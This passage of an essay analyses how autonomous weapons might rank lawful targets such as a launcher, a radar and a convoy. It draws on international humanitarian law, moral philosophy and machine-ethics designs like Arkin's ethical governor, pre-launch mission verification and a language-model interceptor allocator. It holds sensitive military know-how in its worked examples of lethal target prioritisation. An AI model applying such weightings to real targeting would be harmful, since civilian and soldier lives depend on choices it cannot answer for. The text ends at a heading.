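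Before launching a Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon, an operator decides that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The weapon carries out most of the remaining steps, and it recognises a radar by the signal that makes it a hostile radar. A weapon that looks for several kinds of vehicle identifies them by learned visual features, so its reliability depends on how well those features match the ones that make a vehicle a lawful target. It may also have to rank the vehicles it finds and track the chosen one until impact.

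Sari argues that nobody can complete verification when switching on a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, and none has been chosen yet. A person may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape under the trees is a launcher or a lorry. Sari concludes that, for the same reason, people cannot finish the proportionality assessment or fully comply with Article 57(3) until the machine has chosen its targets.

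That seems right for proportionality, which is a check on an attack already chosen, but less so for Article 57(3), which is a rule about how to choose. If the drone ranked its targets first and considered civilians afterwards, it could reject the launcher as too dangerous to them, but it would never have compared the launcher with a radar that it could attack at less risk to civilians. The software therefore needs an estimate of civilian harm for every candidate before it ranks any of them, and someone must decide before launch how close two targets' military advantages have to be to count as "similar".

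Sari describes three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which slows it down. It can make the assessments itself, though Sari thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough to assess proportionality. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Breaking off is the safest option legally, but the launcher beside the farmhouse could then fire.

The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must make these legal judgments and cannot delegate them to a machine, so users have to assess every possible strike in advance. It therefore wants tight limits on the area, duration and targets of any mission. Sari replies that if people had to do all this legal work before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because part of the work is impossible before launch, a conclusion the ICRC rejects. In Sari's view, the treaty does not reserve the work for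 humans, but it requires their involvement where that is feasible and would make verification more reliable, other things being equal.

The ICRC's limits may be wise even if Sari is right about the treaty. On a mission over empty desert with one type of target, the machine has few comparisons to get wrong.

Verification also takes time. If the drone needs three minutes to check each of four shapes and the launcher will fire in five minutes, the drone must choose which shape to check first, so it has to rank them roughly before identifying any of them.

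### Whether a machine can apply proportionality

Zając separates a proportionality judgment into three parts, which different people or machines can do. The first is estimating the civilian harm, which is mostly physics, and armed forces already use software for it. The second is assessing the military advantage. The third is deciding whether the harm is excessive, which Zając thinks software cannot do without a human-level understanding of the world.

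That last claim dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. More capable software would not remove another obstacle, however. A machine could learn from examples of correct judgments, but Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could agree on the answers to enough cases. Without those cases, it would also be hard to test whether the machine had learned to judge correctly.

Zając therefore asks whether people can make the judgment beforehand, and offers three solutions. The weapon can operate where there are no civilians, as in most air and naval combat. For a strike on one known target, a commander can set a limit on civilian harm, and the machine cancels the attack if its estimate is higher. For targets that the weapon finds itself, commanders can decide every few days how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a target of each class, such as a tank, on a given part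 of the front.

Several lawyers have objected to assigning values to targets and civilian lives in this way. Marcus Wagner holds that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a particular moment is worth. Zając replies that an estimate can stay valid for some hours, and that gunners already rely on such estimates when they fire shells that take time to land. Louise Doswald-Beck thinks it is impossible to say that a factory is worth a given number of civilian lives. Zając agrees there is no exact number, but thinks reasonable people would nearly always reject a hundred deaths for one tank and would usually accept one death.

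This reply is only partly convincing. Agreement that one is acceptable and a hundred is too many doesn't settle the many numbers in between, and the tag has to be a specific number. A cautious commander could set it at one, where there is most agreement, and accept that the weapon won't carry out some lawful attacks.

Daniele Amoroso fears that assigning numerical values would reduce a moral judgment to counting. Zając compares these values to the formulas that doctors use in triage, or that health officials used to allocate COVID vaccines. The comparison is helpful, but those formulas distribute help, and the people they cover generally want the system to work, which gives them a reason to accept the formula that civilians near a tank don't have.

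Price tags also cause a problem for ranking that Zając doesn't discuss. A launcher's tag reflects what any launcher is worth on that part of the front, so it ignores the extra value of one that is about to fire at a platoon. Zając regards this as an advantage because a machine that undervalues its targets will attack less often, but that is true only when the alternative is to hold fire. A drone that has to choose among targets will attack something else instead. If the tag allows one civilian death and attacking the launcher would kill two civilians, the drone may attack the radar. The platoon then comes under fire, even though a commander on the spot would have judged the attack on the launcher proportionate.

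### How much risk soldiers should take to spare civilians

Setting the tag for that launcher means comparing the lives of soldiers and civilians. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed an order of priority for a state fighting terrorism. They ranked the safety of the state's own soldiers above that of uninvolved civilians on the other side, unless the state effectively controls the area where those civilians live. They argued that soldiers are citizens in uniform, often conscripts, and that the state owes them a good justification for any risk. They still required the army to minimise civilian harm and respect proportionality.

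The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer argued against this view in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009. They said that the limits on war depend on the difference between people who fight and people who don't, not on the difference between one's own people and others. In their view, soldiers have weapons and training, so they should not shift their risks onto people who have neither. Margalit and Walzer proposed that an army should take as much care around foreign civilians as it would around its own citizens, but they did not demand that soldiers accept unlimited risk.

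The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, argues that a nation may favour its own civilians over the enemy's, but should give its soldiers' lives about the same weight as those of enemy civilians. Zając applies this to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. After trying other ways to clear a building, the captain fired missiles at it while a mother and child were inside. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, Hurka's view would allow the strike, but it would not allow killing six civilians to save the two soldiers.

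Suppose the launcher would kill four soldiers on average if left alone. One munition has an even chance of stopping it, so firing saves two soldiers on average but kills two civilians in the farmhouse. This one-for-one trade is right at Hurka's limit. Kasher and Yadlin's ranking favours firing, unless the attack is disproportionate. Margalit and Walzer would have the commander ask whether the drone should fire if the farmhouse held two of the country's own citizens. This question helps anyone setting priorities notice a preference for the country's own citizens that a single target value would hide.

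### When the attacker has no life to lose

Part of this dispute disappears when the attacker is a drone, because nobody owes a drone a justification for putting it in danger, as they would a citizen in uniform. Zając notes that autonomous weapons could "shoot second" or be sacrificed to limit civilian harm, which commanders could not ask of people. If flying lower would show who is in the farmhouse, both sides should want the drone to fly lower, even if it might be destroyed. The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon.

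But the troops the drone is protecting can still die. Suppose attacking the launcher from a low approach would cut expected civilian deaths from two to 0.5, but carries a 30 percent chance that the enemy shoots the drone down before it can fire.

| Approach | Soldiers saved on average | Civilians killed on average |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Low | 1.4 | 0.35 |

On average, flying low leads to 0.6 more soldier deaths and 1.65 fewer civilian deaths. At Hurka's rate, the drone should clearly fly low. If a programmer turned Kasher and Yadlin's ranking into a strict priority, the drone would fly high however many civilians flying low could spare, up to the limit set by proportionality. They may not have meant their ranking to be that strict, but a programmer has to decide whether to treat it that way.

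Margalit and Walzer's argument is also a little weaker here. They had in mind soldiers who run risks in their own attack and can use their training to protect themselves. The platoon may not know that the drone exists, and training is little help against rockets that arrive without warning. But the platoon benefits from the attack and the family in the farmhouse doesn't, which is still a reason for the soldiers to bear more of the risk. Spare drones would ease the problem, because another could attack if the first were lost, but a shortage of munitions makes it less likely that there are any.

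### Whether enemy soldiers' lives should count

The launcher also has a crew, but the legal test of proportionality counts harm to civilians and their property, not harm to enemy soldiers who are still fighting. The law forbids any attack on soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless, so they cannot be ranked even as low-priority targets.

Whether the remaining enemy soldiers matter morally depends partly on whether combatants on both sides are morally equal. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that they have an equal right to kill each other, even if one side started the war unjustly, because each threatens the other. Jeff McMahan rejected this in *Killing in War* (2009). He thinks soldiers who defend their country against an unjust attack keep their right not to be shot, just as a police officer does when pointing a gun at a murderer.

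If McMahan is right and the drone belongs to the aggressor, killing the launcher's crew is wrong, even to save the platoon, and no ranking of targets could change that. But both sides usually believe their cause is just, and the same software could serve either. Even McMahan accepts that the law should, at least for now, treat soldiers on both sides alike. A designer can hardly avoid doing the same, though this doesn't settle whether the attack is right.

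Enemy lives still have value in Walzer's view, since permission to kill someone is not a reason to do it. If two radars are equally valuable and equally easy to hit, but one has a crew of six and the other is operated remotely, the drone should attack the one without a crew. The legal scholar Gabriella Blum went further in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), arguing that attackers should use the least harmful means that would achieve their military purpose.

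Giving enemy soldiers' lives full weight goes too far. If the launcher has a crew of five, firing at it kills 2.5 of them on average and saves two soldiers, so the attack would be forbidden if every life counted equally. Yet most people think it permissible to kill several attackers to save one victim. If each enemy death counted for a tenth as much, the crew's expected deaths would count as only 0.25. At the same weight, the expected deaths from attacking a convoy with twenty drivers would count as 1.6, which might well move the convoy down the list. A tenth is arbitrary, but even a low weight can matter when the target is crowded and poses no immediate threat.

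A score could also err in the opposite direction by counting enemy deaths as a gain. Armed forces often measure success partly by enemy casualties, and a drone scored on casualties would choose the radar with the crew. It is better to score the loss of the radar instead. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments agreed that the only legitimate aim in war was to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers was enough to achieve it.

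### People who die because a target was left alone

Proportionality and Article 57(3) both deal with harm that an attack causes. They do not directly count people who die because the drone attacked something else. Suppose a launcher is aiming at a town and will kill twelve civilians on average if it is not destroyed. Attacking the launcher would kill two civilians, and attacking a radar of similar military value would kill none. Under a literal reading of Article 57(3), the drone should attack the radar, even though the launcher would then fire on the town.

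One way to avoid this result is to count protecting the town as part of the military advantage of destroying the launcher, so that the two advantages are no longer similar. Lawyers disagree about whether saving civilians is a *military* advantage. Article 58 of the Protocol requires each side to protect civilians under its control, mainly through measures such as moving them away from military targets, but it doesn't oblige anyone to attack a launcher.

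The difference between killing and letting die also matters here. Philippa Foot explained it in 1967 by arguing that duties not to harm people are stronger than duties to help them. Deaths from omission can still count on this view. The drone has an even chance of destroying the launcher, so attacking it saves six townspeople on average and kills two other civilians. If taking one life is justified only when it saves at least *k* others, the attack is justified when *k* is 3 or less. Someone who requires five lives saved for each one taken would not attack the launcher.

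The enemy crew would bear most of the blame for shelling the town, but that doesn't make it less important to stop the rockets. A commander who could have stopped them and didn't would owe the survivors an explanation.

Counting the deaths that result from not attacking a target can favour people who are not yet in danger. Suppose the radar, if it survives, will guide missiles at next week's bombers and kill three aircrew on average. Attacking it with a 0.8 chance of success would save an average of 2.4 aircrew, while attacking the launcher that threatens the platoon would save two soldiers. The radar now looks like the better choice, even though the platoon is in immediate danger and the aircrew are still at their base.

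But another weapon could destroy the radar before next week, while nothing else can reach the launcher in time. If there is an even chance that another weapon will destroy the radar, the drone's shot at it saves only 1.2 aircrew on average, and the launcher is again the better target. The drone should choose by how much difference its shot makes rather than by how dangerous the target is. This gives urgent threats some priority without assuming that people in danger now matter more than people in danger later.

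Zając writes that commanders can usually estimate roughly how many people an attack will kill, but can seldom estimate how many it will save. Software that ignores whatever it can't estimate well will therefore tend to leave out the people an attack could save.

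## Software designs for ethical choice

Since the late 2000s, researchers have proposed several ways to build legal and moral limits into a weapon's software, mostly to prevent wrongful attacks, such as one on a hospital. When a launcher and a radar are both lawful targets, the choice between them usually depends on another part of the software or on a number a person entered.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

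Lin and colleagues described three types of design in their 2008 study for the US Navy. In a top-down design, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the software. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns by trial and error, and its trainers reward it for behaving well. A hybrid design combines written rules with learning.

If a top-down drone has only prohibitions, and they allow an attack on either the launcher or the radar, its rules give no basis for choosing between them. Rules that set goals, such as "protect friendly troops", do give a basis, but they can conflict. Lin and colleagues give Isaac Asimov's three ranked laws of robotics as an example. The robots in Asimov's science fiction get stuck when two people give them contradictory orders, or when protecting one person might harm another. Ranking the rules doesn't help in these cases, because both options fall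 under the same rule. The drone would have this problem if the launcher threatened a platoon and the radar threatened aircrew, since "protect friendly troops" covers both.

A top-down designer could instead use a single principle, such as the utilitarian one of choosing the action with the best overall consequences. In principle this always gives an answer, but Lin and colleagues doubted that a robot could work out the consequences in time. Faster computers help with the arithmetic but don't make it much easier to predict how the loss of one radar will affect a campaign. The designer would still have to decide how much each consequence matters.

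A bottom-up drone will always make some choice, because a trained system always produces an output, but it may be hard to tell what the choice is based on. Lin and colleagues thought that learning works best with one clear goal and is less likely to give a clear answer when there are several. Trainers can combine several goals into one reward, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each, and other details of the training can affect the drone's choices just as much.

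Suppose trainers reward the drone in simulated exercises for every friendly life it saves. As in an earlier example, a shot at the launcher saves two soldiers on average today, and a shot at the radar saves 2.4 aircrew next week. If each exercise lasts one day, attacking the radar brings no reward, so the drone learns to prefer the launcher, whereas with two-week exercises it learns to prefer the radar. Somebody may have chosen the length to save computing time, without realising that it would decide which target the drone attacked.

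Lin and colleagues preferred a hybrid because people also acquire moral skill through both rules and experience. They suggested training a military robot to have a limited set of virtues suited to its role, and using it only in situations where those virtues would serve it well. When the written rules permit attacking either the launcher or the radar, the robot would choose according to its trained character. Loyalty to comrades might lead it to choose the launcher, while devotion to the mission might lead it to choose the radar. Lin and colleagues recognised that engineers would have to determine which virtue should apply in a given situation, but did not propose a method.

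For the near future, they recommended programming robots with the laws of war and the rules of engagement instead of a full morality. This avoids many arguments about ethical theory, but it doesn't help a robot choose between two targets it is allowed to attack.

### How Arkin's ethical governor works

The best-known top-down design is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed with money from the US Army. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a safe speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it handles a proposed attack:

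1. The robot's control software proposes an attack on a particular target.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot can try to get a better look.
4. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
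5. It looks for an obligation. The rules of engagement must contain at least one order that requires the attack, or the robot doesn't fire.
6. It searches the available weapons and ways of using them for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If even the best combination would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the governor blocks the attack.
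7. It lets the attack go ahead or suppresses it. After suppressing an attack, it reports the reason to the operator and to the planning software, which can look for another plan.

Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated aircraft. In one scenario the aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another it found a convoy close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a way of attacking that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

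Arkin and colleagues assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately, which they acknowledged was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. It was also unclear whether anyone would use the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get little or no feedback from the Pentagon.

### What a filter leaves undecided

The governor judges one proposed attack at a time. If attacks on the launcher and the radar would both pass every check, the drone fires first at whichever target the control software proposes first. In the prototype's scenarios, the control software proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so the aircraft would have attacked permitted targets in the order it came across them. Its flight path would have determined the priorities, much as it does under a rule of attacking the nearest target.

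A filter that only permits or forbids targets can't rank the ones it permits, however good its rules are. Having the governor check every target before the drone fires at any doesn't change this. Suppose the drone can see the launcher, the radar, the convoy and a bus. The governor rules out the bus and passes the other three, but its results don't determine which of the six possible orders the drone should attack them in.

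The obligations in step 5 make the problem worse. If the rules of engagement require attacks on both launchers and radars, a drone with one munition cannot meet both obligations. The governor requires only one obligation to apply before it permits an attack, so it would allow either. It also wouldn't detect that the other obligation was unmet, because it reviews only the attacks that the control software proposes.

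Step 6 does use a measure of importance. In the prototype, people assigned each target a level of military necessity from 1 to 5 in advance, and a higher level allowed more harm to civilians. The governor used the level only to decide how much harm to accept, not to compare targets. A programmer could reuse it by having the drone attack targets with the highest level first, but with only five levels there would be many ties. Worse, a commander who moved the launcher from level 4 to 5 to put it ahead of the radar would also raise the civilian harm allowed in an attack on the launcher from medium to high, under the prototype's table.

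A designer could try to make the filter rank targets by adding a prohibition, such as "never attack a radar while a launcher is in view", so that only the launcher would pass. But this ban gives launchers strict priority, so it would rule out an easy shot at the radar even when the drone had little chance of hitting the launcher. Somebody also has to decide that launchers come first, because the governor can reliably enforce that decision but can't make it.

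The governor is still a reasonable design. Arkin's team meant it as an addition to a robot that already had mission-planning software, and keeping the part that prevents war crimes small and separate lets people check it thoroughly. But a robot with a good governor does not necessarily make good choices.

A governor can also miss a pattern, because it considers each attack separately. A drone that flew past six launchers to attack six radars might break no rule in any single attack. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that existing governors judge individual actions or short plans, and proposes adding up a machine's departures from acceptable behaviour over a longer period. That could reveal the neglected launchers, if someone had first decided how often a drone should favour them.

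### Designs that compare outcomes

Some later designs compare options instead of only filtering them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an experiment in which Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield put Asimov's laws into a small humanoid robot. Every few seconds, the robot's software simulated what would happen if the robot continued its plan. It penalized harm to people most, disobedience less, and damage to the robot least. If it predicted a penalty, it gave the robot new goals that would reduce the penalty.

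This kind of software, called a consequence engine, could choose between the launcher and the radar, because the penalty for leaving one of them standing would normally be larger. But the penalties are in effect target values, and somebody has to set them. Nallur warns that they also make the robot's ethics fragile, since a small change in the code, even a typing error that the computer accepts, could reverse its priorities. A governor with a mistyped rule might block a lawful attack or allow an unlawful one, and a test could show that it had broken the law. A mistyped penalty would be harder to notice, because the consequence engine might attack the convoy before the launcher without doing anything unlawful.

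Another method, published by Louise Dennis and colleagues in 2016, combines a filter with a ranking. They used mathematical checks to show that an autonomous aircraft would choose a plan that broke none of its ethical rules or, if every plan broke some, the plan that raised the least ethical concern. However, if attacking the launcher and attacking the radar both break no rules, the method ranks them equally.

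### The responsibility advisor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan also describe a program they designed, called a responsibility advisor, to make sure that people understand what they are authorising. Before launch, the operator logs in, gives the date of their last training, and picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The program then shows the mission's obligations, with case studies from real events, and the operator has to accept each obligation separately. It also shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

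The program also lets people override the governor. Two people must separately authorise an attack that the governor has blocked, and the system immediately reports the override to higher authorities. One person can stop an attack that the governor has allowed. Making it much easier to stop the drone than to make it fire is sensible when the danger is a war crime, but less clearly right when stopping the drone leaves a platoon under fire.

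Arkin and colleagues designed the governor to require an obligation because they think the lack of a prohibition is not enough to justify a robot killing, and because an explicit order makes it easier to trace who authorised the attack. But the operator accepts each obligation separately. Someone could accept an order to attack launchers on one screen and an order to attack radars on the next, then launch the drone without knowing which it would attack if it found both.

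Designers could easily add a screen that showed two or three likely conflicts and what the drone would do in each, but operators might not read it carefully. In the team's test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios based on real events, including one in 2006 when the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times, but the team did not test whether people make better decisions after seeing them.

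Arkin and colleagues also kept most machine learning out of the ethical software. One component could adjust the governor's constraints based on experience, but only between missions, and the program had to explain any change to the operator before the next launch.

### Checking a mission before launch

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California have concentrated on checking a mission before it begins, whereas a governor works during the mission. Their work grew out of experiments with underwater vehicles, which are often out of contact for long periods. The school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* describes the aim as giving commanders confidence that a machine will do what they tell it to and won't do what they forbid.

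Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*. Planners write the mission in a formal language as a chart of goals. Each goal has three exits: for success, for final failure, and for when the vehicle detects that continuing would break a constraint, such as a boundary or a requirement to ask permission. A mission for a drone with one munition might look like this:

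| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails | If it would break a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for a launcher for up to 20 minutes | Go to 2 | Go to 3 | Return to base |
| 2. Attack the launcher | Return to base | Return to base | Go to 3 |
| 3. Search for a radar for up to 20 minutes | Go to 4 | Return to base | Return to base |
| 4. Attack the radar | Return to base | Return to base | Return to base |

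Software translates the chart into logical statements and checks them. It can confirm that the drone is capable of every goal and that at least one route through the chart could complete the mission. More importantly, it can prove that no route leads the drone to break a constraint. An earlier paper, *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2017), compares this checking to the review that human orders get from the chain of command. Software has the advantage of checking every branch, even where a tired or hurried reviewer might skip one.

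The proof assumes that the drone can recognise the constraints the planners say it can, and the software doesn't check this. If the planners state that the drone can detect civilians near a launcher, the proof will succeed even if the drone can't. The conditions for success and failure are also recorded outside the logic, in text and diagrams for the developers and commanders. The check therefore shows that the drone will obey its constraints if its sensors and software work as described.

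The check also does not establish that the launcher should come first. If the planners swapped the launcher and the radar throughout the chart and the same constraints applied, the software would also approve the new mission. Brutzman and colleagues note that many other researchers have studied how a machine should reason about competing ethical priorities, whereas their own work assumes that the mission plan has already resolved them.

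The chart does have advantages for someone setting priorities. An officer with no training in programming can see that the drone will look for a launcher first. The time limits also specify how long the drone should wait for a better target, which a ranked list does not. The planners had to choose a limit, in this case 20 minutes, and the officer can see it and object.

However, a chart this simple makes the drone rigid. While searching for a launcher, it will fly past a radar it could easily destroy, and the radar may have moved by the time it comes back. Planners can add branches for such cases, but there would soon be too many to draw, so they would probably write a rule for ranking whatever the drone sees. The software could then confirm that the mission used the rule, but not that the rule was good.

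### What the halting problem shows

It might seem that better checking software could eventually settle every question about how a machine will behave. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proved that it can't. They reached this result through four versions of the trolley problem, a well-known thought experiment about a runaway trolley:

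1. The trolley is heading for some children. You can divert it, but then it will hit some workers on another track. Neither choice is simply right.
2. The trolley is heading for an empty track, but a notorious criminal is standing at the switch and seems about to send it towards the workers. You can stop her only by shooting her. She is in fact about to change her mind, and you have no way of knowing.
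3. She does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. Shooting her would injure her for nothing, but you don't know about the rust.
4. She has written new software to control the switch, and hands over all of its code. A robot must release her if the software will never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and detain her if it ever could.

In the fourth case, unlike the others, there is a right answer and the robot has all the information that determines it. Even so, no program can find that answer every time.

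The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program H could always do this, we could write a program C that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code. C runs for ever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Suppose we give C its own code. If C stops, H must have output no, and if C runs for ever, H must have output yes. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

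Englert and colleagues connect this to the switch. For any program P and its input, the criminal could write switch software that measures the length of the signal it receives, runs P for that many steps, and sends the trolley at the workers only if P has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous for some signal if and only if P eventually stops. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

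This means that any robot guard will give a wrong answer or no answer about some switch software. Englert and colleagues accept that such cases may be rare or artificial. The robot could also avoid ever releasing someone whose software was dangerous by detaining the programmer whenever it failed to prove the software safe within an hour, though it would then detain some innocent people. The proof also allows signals of any length. A real controller has limited memory, so a computer could in principle check everything the controller might do, though this could take far too long. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

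The theorem has little bearing on the choice between the launcher and the radar. Once the drone has a value for each, the comparison is instant and always finishes. The drone's difficulty is more like the first trolley case, in which nobody has established which option is better. The other two cases also have close equivalents, since the launcher's crew may be about to surrender or may have run out of rockets. Human officers also face all three problems.

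The theorem does matter for inspecting the weapon's own software. No tool can determine, for every possible program, whether it will always behave correctly, but engineers can choose to write a kind of program that can be checked. Brutzman and colleagues gave up an early version of their checker, written in the programming language Prolog, because it was potentially undecidable, meaning that there might be no method guaranteed to settle every check. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a precise specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a supplied proof is straightforward, even though no program can find one in every case. But the proof shows only that the software meets its specification, so if the specification puts radars first by mistake, the software will too.

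Englert and colleagues would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, and they feared that a government might use their theorem to excuse a war crime as mathematically unavoidable. That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem doesn't show that any particular mistake was unavoidable.

### A language model in place of fixed weights

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (November 2025), Johannes Autenrieb and Ole Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center used a general-purpose language model to match air-defence interceptors to incoming threats. The usual software scores each pairing of interceptor and threat, using fixed weights for factors such as distance, speed and the importance of what is under attack. Autenrieb and Ostermann call these weights brittle, because weights that suit one raid may not suit the next. Their model received a description of the situation at regular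 intervals. Conventional software checked that its answers were usable and could take over if they weren't.

They tested the system in one simulated raid, with ten interceptors defending three sites against ten threats. It stopped all ten, but the conventional methods did about as well, so the test shows that a language model can do the job but not that it does it better. There was also an interceptor for every threat, so the model never had to use priorities to decide which threat to leave alone. The model was small and newer ones have long surpassed it, so the result is a poor guide to what the approach could do now.

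Autenrieb and Ostermann gave the model a danger level for each threat and a priority for each site, along with written instructions to protect the most important sites and avoid needless changes. They removed the weights that combined these factors, but people still decided what mattered.

The main attraction of a language model is that it can use information that a formula has no term for, such as a message that the bombers' raid has been cancelled. The message would not affect a weighted sum unless the sum included a term for cancelled raids.

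The drawback is that nobody can look up the model's priorities. With the weighted sum from the earlier example, anyone can work out that the drone will attack the launcher if the weight on protecting troops is above 0.43. An instruction to protect important sites without making needless changes has no such threshold. The model has to determine how much extra protection justifies a change, and a newer version might produce a different answer for the same instruction.

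Autenrieb and Ostermann see the approach as easier to interpret, partly because the model can produce reasons in plain language. These are easier to read than a table of scores, but they may not match the decision. In the paper's sample reply, the explanation describes reassigning two interceptors, yet the assignment is identical to the previous one. This may be only a mistake in preparing the illustration, but the system acts on the assignment without using the explanation, so it would not detect a real mismatch.

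Autenrieb and Ostermann plan to study combining language models with conventional methods. The model could, for example, adjust the target values and leave the assignment to ordinary software. It might cut the radar's value from 7 to 3 after reading that the raid was off, and record its reason. A governor could still block unlawful attacks, and the commander could limit how far the model may change any value without asking. Staff could read and dispute the new value, though they might never find out why the model chose 3 and not 4. If the convoy's value was 3.5, that difference would determine whether a drone with one munition attacked the convoy or the radar.

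## Moral disagreement and whether judgement can be put into code

Whether the radar should be worth 3 or 4 depends partly on the state of the campaign and partly on morality. Two officers who agree on everything each attack would do can still disagree about which target the drone should attack, because they differ over whose deaths matter most and whether killing is worse than failing to save.

### Three moral views of the same targets

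Suppose the drone has one munition left, and everyone accepts these estimates of each attack's average effects. The radar threatens an ally's bombers.

| Target | People saved by attacking it | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 3 of the country's own soldiers | 1 |
| Radar | 5 allied aircrew | 2 |
| Convoy | 1 of the country's own soldiers | 0 |

A consequentialist judges actions by their results. One who counts every life equally would subtract the deaths from the lives saved and attack the radar, for a net gain of three lives. (We leave enemy soldiers out to keep the sums short, though a consequentialist would normally count them too.)

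On a rights-based view, people have a claim not to be killed, which a better overall outcome does not automatically override. The strictest version would forbid any attack likely to kill a civilian, which leaves only the convoy as a target. A milder version permits such an attack if it saves enough people. If killing one civilian counts as much as saving three people, the convoy still ranks first.

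A third view gives special weight to one's own troops. If their lives count double, the drone should attack the launcher.

| View | Launcher | Radar | Convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | 2 | **3** | 1 |
| Each civilian killed counts three times | 0 | −1 | **1** |
| The country's own soldiers count twice | **5** | 3 | 2 |

A small change within one view can matter as much as a change of view. If killing one civilian counts as much as saving exactly two people, all three targets score 1. If the designer sets that figure at 1.9 instead, the order is radar, launcher, convoy, and raising it to 2.1 reverses the order.

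Real moral theories are less tidy than this. A consequentialist who thought that destroying the launcher would shorten the war might put it first, and defenders of rights disagree about deaths that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend. The case for favouring one's own troops also needs care. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) appeals to a duty to spare one's own soldiers unnecessary risk. That is a good reason to send a drone instead of a pilot, but it doesn't show that saving one soldier matters as much as saving two allied aircrew. That would take a further argument, such as Kasher and Yadlin's about what a state owes its citizens in uniform.

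A designer can't stay neutral by giving everyone equal weight, because that is the first of the three views. Bellaby (2021) makes a similar point about systems of ethics in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* Engineers could program a weapon with Kantian prohibitions, a utilitarian balance of costs and benefits, or the principles of just war theory, but somebody has to choose because these produce very different criteria. Bellaby adds that even the extensive law derived from just war theory may not be detailed enough to program.

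### Acting without knowing which theory is right

A commander might accept every figure in the first table and still not know which moral view is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) think that anyone who takes ethics seriously will normally be in this position, and ask what a conscientious person should do about it.

A policy of following whichever theory seems most likely can make the choice of target depend on how finely someone divides up the theories, which seems wrong. Suppose the commander has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in theory one, which favours the launcher, and 0.4 in theory two, which favours the radar. The policy selects the launcher. But if theory one comes in two versions that differ only in some detail, and the commander gives each a credence of 0.3, theory two becomes the most likely single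 theory and the policy selects the radar.

The policy also ignores how much is at stake under each theory. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who must choose one of three treatments and thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. The first and third treatments are each fine under one theory and extremely wrong under the other. The second is slightly wrong under both. Susan should surely choose the second, even though she is certain it is slightly wrong. Someone who always followed one theory would never choose it.

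They propose maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply its score under each theory by our credence in that theory and add the results. The table shows this for the launcher and the radar, first with the original scores and then with all of theory one's scores doubled.

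| Target | Theory one (credence 0.6) | Theory two (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness | After doubling theory one's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | **12.8** |
| Radar | 7 | 8 | **7.4** | 11.6 |

With the original scores, the radar wins even though the commander thinks theory one is more likely to be right. The launcher leads by only 3 points under theory one, while the radar leads by 6 under theory two, and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 is more than 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

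MacAskill and colleagues defend the method by comparing it with the usual way of handling factual uncertainty. In one of their examples, Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. That seems right, and commanders are often in the same position. An officer who is unsure whether the villagers loading the convoy still count as civilians may not know whether the doubt is about the facts or the principle.

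### Why the theories' scales matter

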